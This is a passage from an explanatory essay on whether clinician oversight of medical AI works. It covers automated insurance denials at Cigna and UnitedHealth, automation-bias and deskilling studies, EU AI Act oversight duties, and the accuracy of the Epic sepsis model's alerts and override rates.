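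One good reply from defenders of clinician review is that clinicians know things the software doesn't. Medical Protection (2025), which supports doctors and dentists facing legal claims, gives professional judgement as part of the usual rationale for review, though it also discusses the limits of review. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, which takes diabetes as its example, points to clinicians' ability to interpret data and keep track of the wider situation. The endocrinologist can move the ultrasound probe to see the nodule from another angle, and can ask how the patient feels about a biopsy, which the tool's accuracy figures don't take into account.

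A second reply, which is correct, is that a safeguard can be useful without being perfect. Catching 22 errors out of 50 is much better than catching none. This shows that review protects some patients from some errors, but a developer or regulator who treats review as a reason to do without other protections is making a mistake. AECL made a similar one when it removed the Therac-25's hardware interlocks.

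Patients also want a clinician involved. In a World Endoscopy Organization survey that *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites, 92.3% of patients considered oversight by an endoscopist necessary. This is a reason to provide oversight and make sure it works, but it is not evidence that oversight catches errors.

The law professor Nicholson Price would rather depend less on clinician oversight. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2026), he argues that giving physicians the final responsibility "poorly reflects the reality of modern medical technology and practice." For now, according to The Regulatory Review, Price wants hospitals to give reviewing clinicians narrow, clearly defined tasks, with training and continuing support. In the long run, he wants developers to test AI with minimal clinician oversight, and experts to audit random samples once it is in use. He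 also expects such systems to help places with few specialists available to review AI decisions.

Price's testing proposal is worth adopting even for people who want to keep clinicians in charge. A trial comparing the tool alone with the tool plus a reviewer would measure what review adds, which people who defend review on safety grounds only assume. Random audits are a weaker substitute for review when a single error can do serious harm, because they find most bad decisions late or not at all. Whether a clinician should have the final say over a tool that is usually more accurate is a separate ethical question.

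### Insurance reviews in seconds

Insurance decisions are a harder case because the reviewing doctor never meets the patient. Many US states require an insurer's own doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, used a system called PxDx to compare each claim with a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for a given diagnosis. The system flagged mismatches, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. Judging from their description, PxDx was a simple matching program that needed no machine learning.

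According to internal records the reporters saw, Cigna doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A later ProPublica investigation, which the campaign group PNHP republished, reported that Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for a decision on whether to approve care in advance. At that pace, the 300,000 denials would have taken 20,000 hours, roughly two months of full-time work for 60 doctors.

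Former employees said that Cigna's doctors did not open the patient's file, so the doctors had formal authority over each denial but met almost none of the other listed conditions. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the record and found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

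Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so denied nobody care. It also disputed that its doctors denied claims without examining them, but declined to elaborate. But Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told the reporters that neither doctors nor nurses reviewed these claims. He defended the practice as a cheap way of refusing claims that Cigna had a right to refuse.

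The courts have not settled the dispute. Patients sued in California in July 2023, and Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to proceed in March 2025. He dismissed the claims that Cigna had improperly denied benefits to six named plaintiffs, but let them amend those claims. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, he also agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. The *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* joint stipulation (2026), filed in August, shows that both sides were still gathering evidence. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, and the parties had agreed to coordinate witness interviews with a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut.

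nH Predict, the tool in dispute at UnitedHealth, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023, families of patients on the company's Medicare Advantage plans (private insurance that replaces the government's standard cover for older Americans) allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to cut off payment against the advice of treating doctors, and disciplined employees who departed from them. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need. In February 2025 a federal judge let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith go forward and dismissed the others, without deciding whether the allegations were true. If they are true, employees had the authority to disagree with the tool but were disciplined for using that authority.

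Critics of both insurers point to successful appeals. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs allege that over 90% of appealed denials are reversed. ProPublica reported that a letter from Congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers cited a reversal rate of about 80% for a different group of Cigna's denials. These figures suggest a problem, but they don't show what share of all denials were mistaken, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, so most of any mistaken denials would have stood.

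PxDx also shows why it is not enough to ask only whether humans were in control. The system responded reliably to its managers' reasons, and the executives who built it understood what it did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. The executives arguably had that control, while the doctors who signed the letters did not. Ji (2026) similarly argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that debates about oversight centre on the professional and neglect whether the person affected can understand and question the decision. An outsider who read his file made the difference for van Terheyden.

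### Who takes the blame

When such arrangements fail, blame tends to fall on the person nearest the outcome. Elish calls that person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while the operator of an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. After Three Mile Island, newspapers reported "human error" on their front pages, although the control room had given the operators incorrect information.

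The way a system is certified can lead to its operator being blamed when something goes wrong. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, even though decades of research show that people handle sudden handovers badly. If the handover fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the failure is attributed to the pilot. In her counterexample, the Therac-25, the software plainly failed to do what its designers intended, most of the publicity came after months of inquiry, and the press blamed the computer. Much medical AI is more like the autopilot. If a sepsis alarm misses patients at the rate its maker stated, it has not malfunctioned, so attention turns to the nurse.

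The same problem has a legal side. *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the York researchers, argues that the standard design, in which software recommends and a clinician accepts or replaces the recommendation, can reduce the clinician to a "sense check" who is still legally accountable. Holding clinicians liable for what they sign gives them a reason to check it, but this works only if they are able to check, and the threat of a lawsuit won't give the junior doctor more than ten seconds for each summary.

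Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a fairer test, drawn partly from aviation. Pilots have a duty to check beforehand whether their equipment will let them do their job, and designers have a duty to make that check possible. A doctor deserves blame if she had a usable way to verify an output and didn't use it. If the hospital gave her no such way, responsibility lies with the people who bought the tool and planned her shift, or with a developer who concealed its limits.

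Experiments suggest that the public cares how a doctor works with AI. Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues ran two studies on how people react to a hospital after a patient is harmed. Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science, where some of the team work, reports that participants were more likely to hold the hospital responsible, complain and consider legal action when AI was involved than when only a human physician was. These reactions were weaker if the physician had reviewed and interpreted the AI's recommendation instead of just relying on it.

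Hospitals therefore have a reason to give doctors time for real review, but also a reason to make review look thorough, because participants responded to how involved the physician seemed. The studies did not test whether involvement catches errors. The lower ratings of the hospital's responsibility also do not show where the blame went, and some of it may have moved to the doctor.

### What European law will require

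The EU AI Act makes several of the conditions for control legal duties. Article 14 requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limits, interpret their output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

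*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* applies these duties to software that rules out prostate cancer on MRI scans without a radiologist reading every one. Scans with uncertain results go to manual review. Staff must also be able to override a result, for instance when the image is poor, and send the case to a radiologist with a note explaining why. They need to understand both the software and how prostate MRI works in their hospital.

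The two articles address information, skill and authority fairly directly. Neither sets a minimum review time, although "support" could reasonably include time, and neither protects a clinician whose employer dislikes overrides. A hospital could install a stop button that meets the rule and still schedule so many cases that clinicians have no time to consider using it.

The vast majority of AI medical devices will fall under these rules because European law requires an outside body to assess them before sale, which makes them high-risk, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The rules do not yet apply to these devices. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on July 27, 2026, moved their start date from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028, according to the law firm Cooley. Lawmakers delayed the high-risk rules mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance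 were not ready. The same regulation softened a duty on companies and users to ensure that their staff understand AI, and gave the Commission and member states a role in helping them develop that understanding.

Until August 2028, hospitals and manufacturers work under the existing device law, which has general safety requirements but none specifically for human oversight. Even then, Article 14 of the AI Act may not apply in its present form to medicine. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent.

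## Relying on AI too much or too little

Even a clinician with enough time, information and authority can use a tool's advice badly. *Over-reliance* means accepting wrong advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting or ignoring correct advice. Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance.

| | Clinician accepts the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice is right | Appropriate acceptance | Under-reliance |
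| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate override |

*Appropriate reliance* means accepting right advice and overriding wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adds that the person must be able to tell right advice from wrong. Someone who accepts all the advice from a tool that is right 95% of the time will get good results, but will also pass on all its errors.

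Researchers usually measure reliance by asking participants for an answer, showing them the AI's advice and then asking for a final answer. In the study *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of images from inside the ear. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of them. They switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these cases. The switch was correct in 379 cases and the other 16 were over-reliance. They rejected the AI's diagnosis in the remaining 104 cases, and their final answer was right in 33 and wrong in 71. Most of the 71 were probably under-reliance, though in some the clinician and the AI may both have been wrong.

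When the clinicians initially disagreed with the AI, they went on to accept its view 79% of the time, but that rate alone is weak evidence of whether they were right to. The full counts show that they accepted at least 84% of the correct advice they had initially disagreed with, but at most a third of the wrong advice, so they could partly tell the two apart.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, such as the belief that a tool will help, and people can report it in a survey, whereas reliance is behaviour that researchers have to observe. A doctor can follow a tool she distrusts because she has no other information, or rarely consult one she trusts.

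Doctors' opinions of AI seem to predict their behaviour poorly. In the experiment in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), doctors chose doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Their enthusiasm for AI was almost unrelated to how closely they followed its recommendations. For *When AI Meets Expertise* (2026), Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists about software that marks possible polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Several doubted that it worked well but kept using it because they expected later versions to improve. A hospital that surveys its staff's trust in a tool will therefore learn little about who would accept a wrong output.

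### Acting wrongly and failing to act

Over-reliance on AI can lead a clinician to act on wrong advice (an *error of commission*) or to fail to act because the system gave no prompt (an *error of omission*).

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* measured errors of commission. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans with and without AI. The least experienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm on the same scans. The most experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times.

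Errors of omission are harder to catch because the screen shows nothing to disagree with. If a sepsis alarm fails to sound and a nurse is reassured by the silence, a log of overrides will not record the error. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects diagnosis, reports that readers' accuracy also fell sharply when an AI missed a cancer.

False reassurance is explicit advice that results in inaction. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases. Each came with an "AI estimated malignancy risk", which the researchers had deliberately made wrong in one of two versions. For the cancer cases, residents early in their training chose the right next step 92% of the time when the estimate was reasonable,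 but 48% of the time when it was far too low. Across all 15 cases, their accuracy fell from 77.3% to 45.3% with the wrong estimates, while that of advanced residents barely changed.

### Experiments with planted errors

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 practising radiologists graded the suspicion of cancer on 50 real mammograms. They were shown suggestions that appeared to come from an AI, but the researchers simulated the system and controlled when it was wrong. According to Sánchez, the first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

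When the AI suggested the right grade, radiologists at every level of experience chose it about 80% of the time. When it suggested a wrong one, the least experienced were correct on 19.8% of mammograms, the moderately experienced on 24.8% and the very experienced on 45.5%. A wrong grade can decide whether a woman has a biopsy, though it does not always mean a missed cancer.

Experience seems to protect against over-reliance, but it may worsen under-reliance. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* tested doctors on Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. In 16% of cases, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first answer even when it matched the AI's suggestion, and less likely to correct a mistake when the AI was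 right.

Teaching doctors about AI is another possible protection. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got the model's own recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

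Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors did not affect scores on the three unaltered cases, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. The course was therefore not enough to keep the errors from affecting physicians' reasoning, but without an untrained group the trial cannot show whether it helped. Because both groups had access to AI, the trial also does not show that doctors would have done better without it.

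### Ignoring the evidence of recovery

A doctor who follows a bad tool might notice over time that its advice doesn't work. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. The physicians imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. They saw 60 fictitious patients, half of whom an AI had labelled highly sensitive to the drug and half only slightly sensitive. For each patient, they chose whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered.

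The labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. But the physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others, and as a result many patients did not get a drug that would have helped them. The physicians also rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others, when the correct rating was 50 for both groups.

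In the second experiment the drug was useless, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was zero.

Following the labels made it harder for physicians to discover that the drug was useless, because they had to leave some patients untreated and compare the results. The average physician left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, but about 19 of the other 30. Most of the untreated patients in this second group recovered, so the necessary evidence was available.

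In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor their view of this AI's reliability predicted how they treated patients. Vinas and colleagues never told them whether anyone had validated the labels, and doctors usually have good reason to follow a tested classification. Real patients also have histories that might have raised doubts. But these physicians learned each outcome at once, while a doctor in practice may learn it months later or never.

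### From planted errors to real patients

These experiments measure what happens when the AI is wrong, but not how often it harms patients. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. Suppose inexperienced readers are right 80% of the time when the suggestion is correct and 20% when it is wrong, whatever the AI's error rate. They would read 62% of mammograms correctly if the AI erred in 30% of cases, but 79% if it erred in 2%.

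Those percentages might be different in clinical practice, however. Clinicians may grow less vigilant when a tool rarely errs, so experiments in which the tool errs often could understate over-reliance on a good tool. They could also overstate it, because participants know that no patient will suffer if they are careless. *Do as AI say*, a 2021 study of how physicians respond to advice, lists among its limitations that it used only eight cases and a web tool that could not reproduce the risk of a real decision or the discussion between colleagues.

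Results from one large trial with real patients are more encouraging. Sánchez reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and cancers found between screenings were no more common. The readers may have followed some wrong AI suggestions, but the gains outweighed any cancers they missed as a result.

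### How reliance changes with use

The experiments with planted errors took place in single sessions, while a hospital may use a tool for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate what a tool does at first from what changes with use. The *immediate effect* compares a doctor using the tool for the first time with one who has never had it. The *habituation effect* compares a doctor who has used it all along with a first-time user. Added together, they give the overall effect:

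overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

Suppose that doctors make the right diagnosis in 70% of cases without a tool, 80% when they first use it and 74% after six months of regular use. The immediate effect is +10 percentage points, the habituation effect is −6 and the overall effect is +4. A one-day study would measure only the immediate effect. The habituation effect would be negative if automation bias grew or if doctors developed alert fatigue, paying less attention to warnings after many that were false or unimportant. It would be positive if doctors learned when to believe the tool.

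Wang and Baiocchi also define a *skilling effect*, which compares doctors who have just lost the tool with doctors who never had it. If the regular users in the example scored 67% on the day the software went down, the skilling effect would be −3 points. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, and only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time.

Barkun and colleagues interviewed 13 endoscopists, who described such changes. Early-career endoscopists tended to respond to every mark the software made. Those in mid-career said they had learned, over a considerable period, to ignore false alarms and decide for themselves which marks deserved attention. Most late-career endoscopists had found the marks distracting and stopped using the software, though several tried it again every few months to see if it had improved. The interviews can suggest patterns, but with so few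 people and no measurements of performance, they cannot establish how common those patterns are.

Changes in doctors' behaviour can also bias the results of a popular trial design, in which whether the doctor sees the AI's advice is randomised for each patient. The same doctors treat both groups, so if using the AI makes them worse at working without it, the comparison group does worse and the AI looks more helpful than it is.

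### Losing the ability to override

*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through disuse. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that each decision to leave a task to AI may be reasonable, but many such decisions together weaken the skill. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about deskilling, although their worry doesn't show that it is happening.

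Some lost skills don't matter. In Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, gives the example of examining a heart without a stethoscope. The gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad replies that AI is different because its performance can worsen as the world around it changes, so it needs long-term human supervision. An endoscopist who can no longer spot a flat polyp unaided cannot notice when the software fails to mark one, even if she has full authority to override it.

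The most discussed evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. The software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. Their main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into bowel cancer.

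The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years' experience on average. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI left them less motivated and less focused when they worked without it.

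### Other explanations for the Polish result

Because this was a before-and-after comparison, anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), considers the extra workload a possible cause. The patients also differed somewhat between the two periods. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result, but the researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred.

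Part of the drop may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by ones closer to the average. The rate at the centre that started highest, at 39.7%, fell by 12.1 percentage points. Without records of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, nobody can check whether they were hurrying.

Another reason for doubt is that colonoscopies done with AI in the same months had a detection rate of 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% that the same doctors had achieved before they had any AI. A pooled analysis of 20 trials, by contrast, had found that AI raises detection by about 8 points. The doctors may have become worse even with the software's help, or that winter's patients and workload may have lowered detection with and without AI. The drop was also small enough to be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that some of the benefit in earlier trials may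 have come from a decline in the comparison groups.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports the objection that two other measures did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had really lost skill. The objection is weak for one of them, the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy. That number dropped from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, which is nearly the same relative drop as in the detection rate, but the study was too small to rule out chance. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did stay level, but the doctors found so few that a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed.

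### Later colonoscopy studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that looked for the same effect and did not find it. The trial followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

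| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group of endoscopists did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before they had it. The inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps with the AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they showed no clear gain once it was removed.

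The trial does not directly contradict the Polish study, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors still used it on some days and not others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors had lost attention more than skill, and a hospital planning to withdraw its software would have less reason to worry about a lasting decline. Patients whose doctors use AI intermittently could still be affected.

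*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) reports on a single centre in Japan where half the examination rooms had AI, so doctors there also worked both with and without it. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over three years. However, doctors may have improved with practice, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

A much larger US study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies at Veterans Health Administration facilities. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where AI was available and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% where it was not. This is good evidence for having the software, but it does not show how well the doctors would do without it.

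Randomised experiments outside medicine show that AI help can weaken later work without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 354 people fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant, which was removed without warning before the final problems. They did worse on those problems than people who had worked alone throughout. Doing fractions for a few minutes is very different from performing colonoscopies for 28 years, but it may be more like a trainee's first weeks.

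Trainees could be at greater risk than the experienced Polish doctors, because they may never acquire the skill. An editorial on the Veterans study, which Calafiore describes, warns that AI could act as a crutch and hide a trainee's weakness until the trainee has to work without it. Barkun and colleagues suggest that doctors early in their careers practise both with and without the software. A hospital could schedule AI-free days, as the Polish centres did, and track each trainee's detection rate on them.

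## Alerts, thresholds and the option to override

A doctor performing a colonoscopy has one patient and one screen to watch, but a ward nurse may get mostly false warnings about 20 patients in a shift while she is busy with something else. She has to dismiss most of the warnings to get her work done, so the software must let her do that without making it too easy to dismiss an important one.

### Why most alarms can be false

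The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct, depends on sensitivity and specificity, but also on how common the condition is. If a share *p* of patients have the condition, correct alarms go off for sensitivity × *p* of all patients and false alarms for (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*). Dividing the correct alarms by all the alarms gives

PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

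Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an evaluation of the model covering more than 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients had sepsis in about 7% of the stays. The model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, according to Patient Safety Solutions.

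Out of 1,000 such patients, 70 have sepsis and the model flags 23 of them. It also flags 17% of the other 930, which is 158 people. Only 23 of the 181 alarms, or about 13%, are correct. The study's figure is 12%, because the exact share of stays with sepsis was slightly below 7%. Most alarms are false despite the specificity of 83% because specificity describes only the patients without sepsis, who outnumber the others by about 13 to 1.

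The next table applies the formula to the Michigan figures and to the better, invented sepsis alarm described earlier.

| Share of patients with sepsis | PPV at 33% sensitivity, 83% specificity | PPV at 80% sensitivity, 90% specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2% | 7% |
| 7% | 13% | 38% |
| 20% | 33% | 67% |

The evaluation also found that 95% of patients without an alarm did not have sepsis, compared with 93% of all patients, so the absence of an alarm provided little added reassurance.

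With a PPV of 12%, staff have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis (1 ÷ 0.12). *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021) corrected this number from the 15 given in the original paper. Eight assessments may be justified to find one case of a deadly disease, provided the alarm identifies patients whom staff have missed. The model rarely did this at Michigan, where it raised alarms in 6,971 stays but identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, roughly one for every 38 of those stays.

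A hospital can cut false alarms by raising the *threshold*, the score at which the alarm goes off, but it will then miss more patients. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the Michigan findings and argued that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would have given them fewer false alarms, but the model was already missing two-thirds of the patients with sepsis at the lower one.

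The two sides also disagreed about what to count as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

### What happened to the sepsis model

Later research suggested why the first version gave so little warning. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers gave it only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection.

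Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. When they set the threshold at each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of its alarms were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. The new version did better at every site and every threshold.

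| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Specificity | Alarms that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest specificity, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct than Oregon's because so few of its patients had sepsis. The alert threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more or far fewer alarms than it expected.

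These figures count each hospital visit once, although the model computes a new score every 15 minutes. To find one patient who will develop sepsis within the next 12 hours, staff have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for eight hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues found that this greatly reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

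Mass General Brigham ran the second version without showing clinicians the scores before deciding whether to use it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Under the definition of sepsis Epic had used to build the model, and at a threshold balancing misses against false alarms, it caught 82% of cases and 11% of its alarms were correct. Under the definition US hospitals use for quality reporting, only about 7% were correct. The alarms and patients were the same, so a hospital should ask which definition any accuracy figure it is shown is based on.

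Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. It's hard to see a good clinical reason for keeping the first version. However, all four systems in the study had tuned the second version on their own data, and the study did not test it without tuning or measure whether either version saves lives.

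### What override rates show

A high share of false alarms encourages alert fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how clinicians can then override alerts out of habit, including those that could prevent harm. A nurse who has responded to seven false alarms in a row may be slower to check the eighth patient.

Clinicians override a large share of drug alerts, the best-studied kind of alert. The review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* covers 23 studies, with average override rates from 46% to 96%. Physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction warnings in 2020 (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*).

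The override rate alone can't show whether the alerts or the clinicians are at fault. Two doctors could each get 100 alerts, ten of them correct, and each override 90. If one heeds the ten correct alerts and the other heeds ten false ones, their override rates are the same, but the second doctor has overridden every correct alert.

Across the 23 studies, reviewers who examined individual cases judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* looked at the 62 US primary care providers who overrode interaction alerts most often between 2009 and 2011. Reviewers considered 68% of a sample of their overrides appropriate. Some of the remaining overrides put patients at risk of sharp falls in blood pressure or damage to the heart.

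A physician who overrides an alert may still agree with it. In the Medina records, Alanazi and colleagues found that the most common reasons for overriding were "will monitor as recommended" (33%) and "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27%). In about 60% of overrides, the physician intended to follow the alert's advice while still prescribing the drugs. A manager who saw only the 92% figure would probably conclude that physicians were ignoring the system.

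Similarly, *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that users overrode 60% of alerts about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. They did so most often because they planned to repeat the measurement, which is sensible before changing a patient's medicine.

Whether clinicians override an alert can depend more on context than on the alert's wording. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines warnings that a patient's genes may slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of these alerts overall, with rates of 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology. In 845 of the 882 overrides, the patient had taken a painkiller of this kind before. When the patient had not, clinicians overrode about 4% of alerts. Those who overrode alerts for previous users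 probably reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug would do so again, which is often right but does not rule out later harm.

### Notices, acknowledgements and hard stops

Designers can choose how forcefully an alert interrupts. A *passive notice*, such as a coloured icon beside a patient's name, requires no response, so it takes little time but is easy to miss. A stronger alert, sometimes called a *soft stop*, blocks the screen until the clinician acknowledges it and perhaps gives a reason. A *hard stop* prevents the action altogether.

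A hard stop is probably the safest response to an order that is never right, such as a dose a hundred times too high, but few orders are that clear. Two drugs that interact dangerously may still be the best choice for a patient for whom every alternative has failed. Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025) note in *SimClinician* that hard stops disrupt work and often lead to unsafe workarounds.

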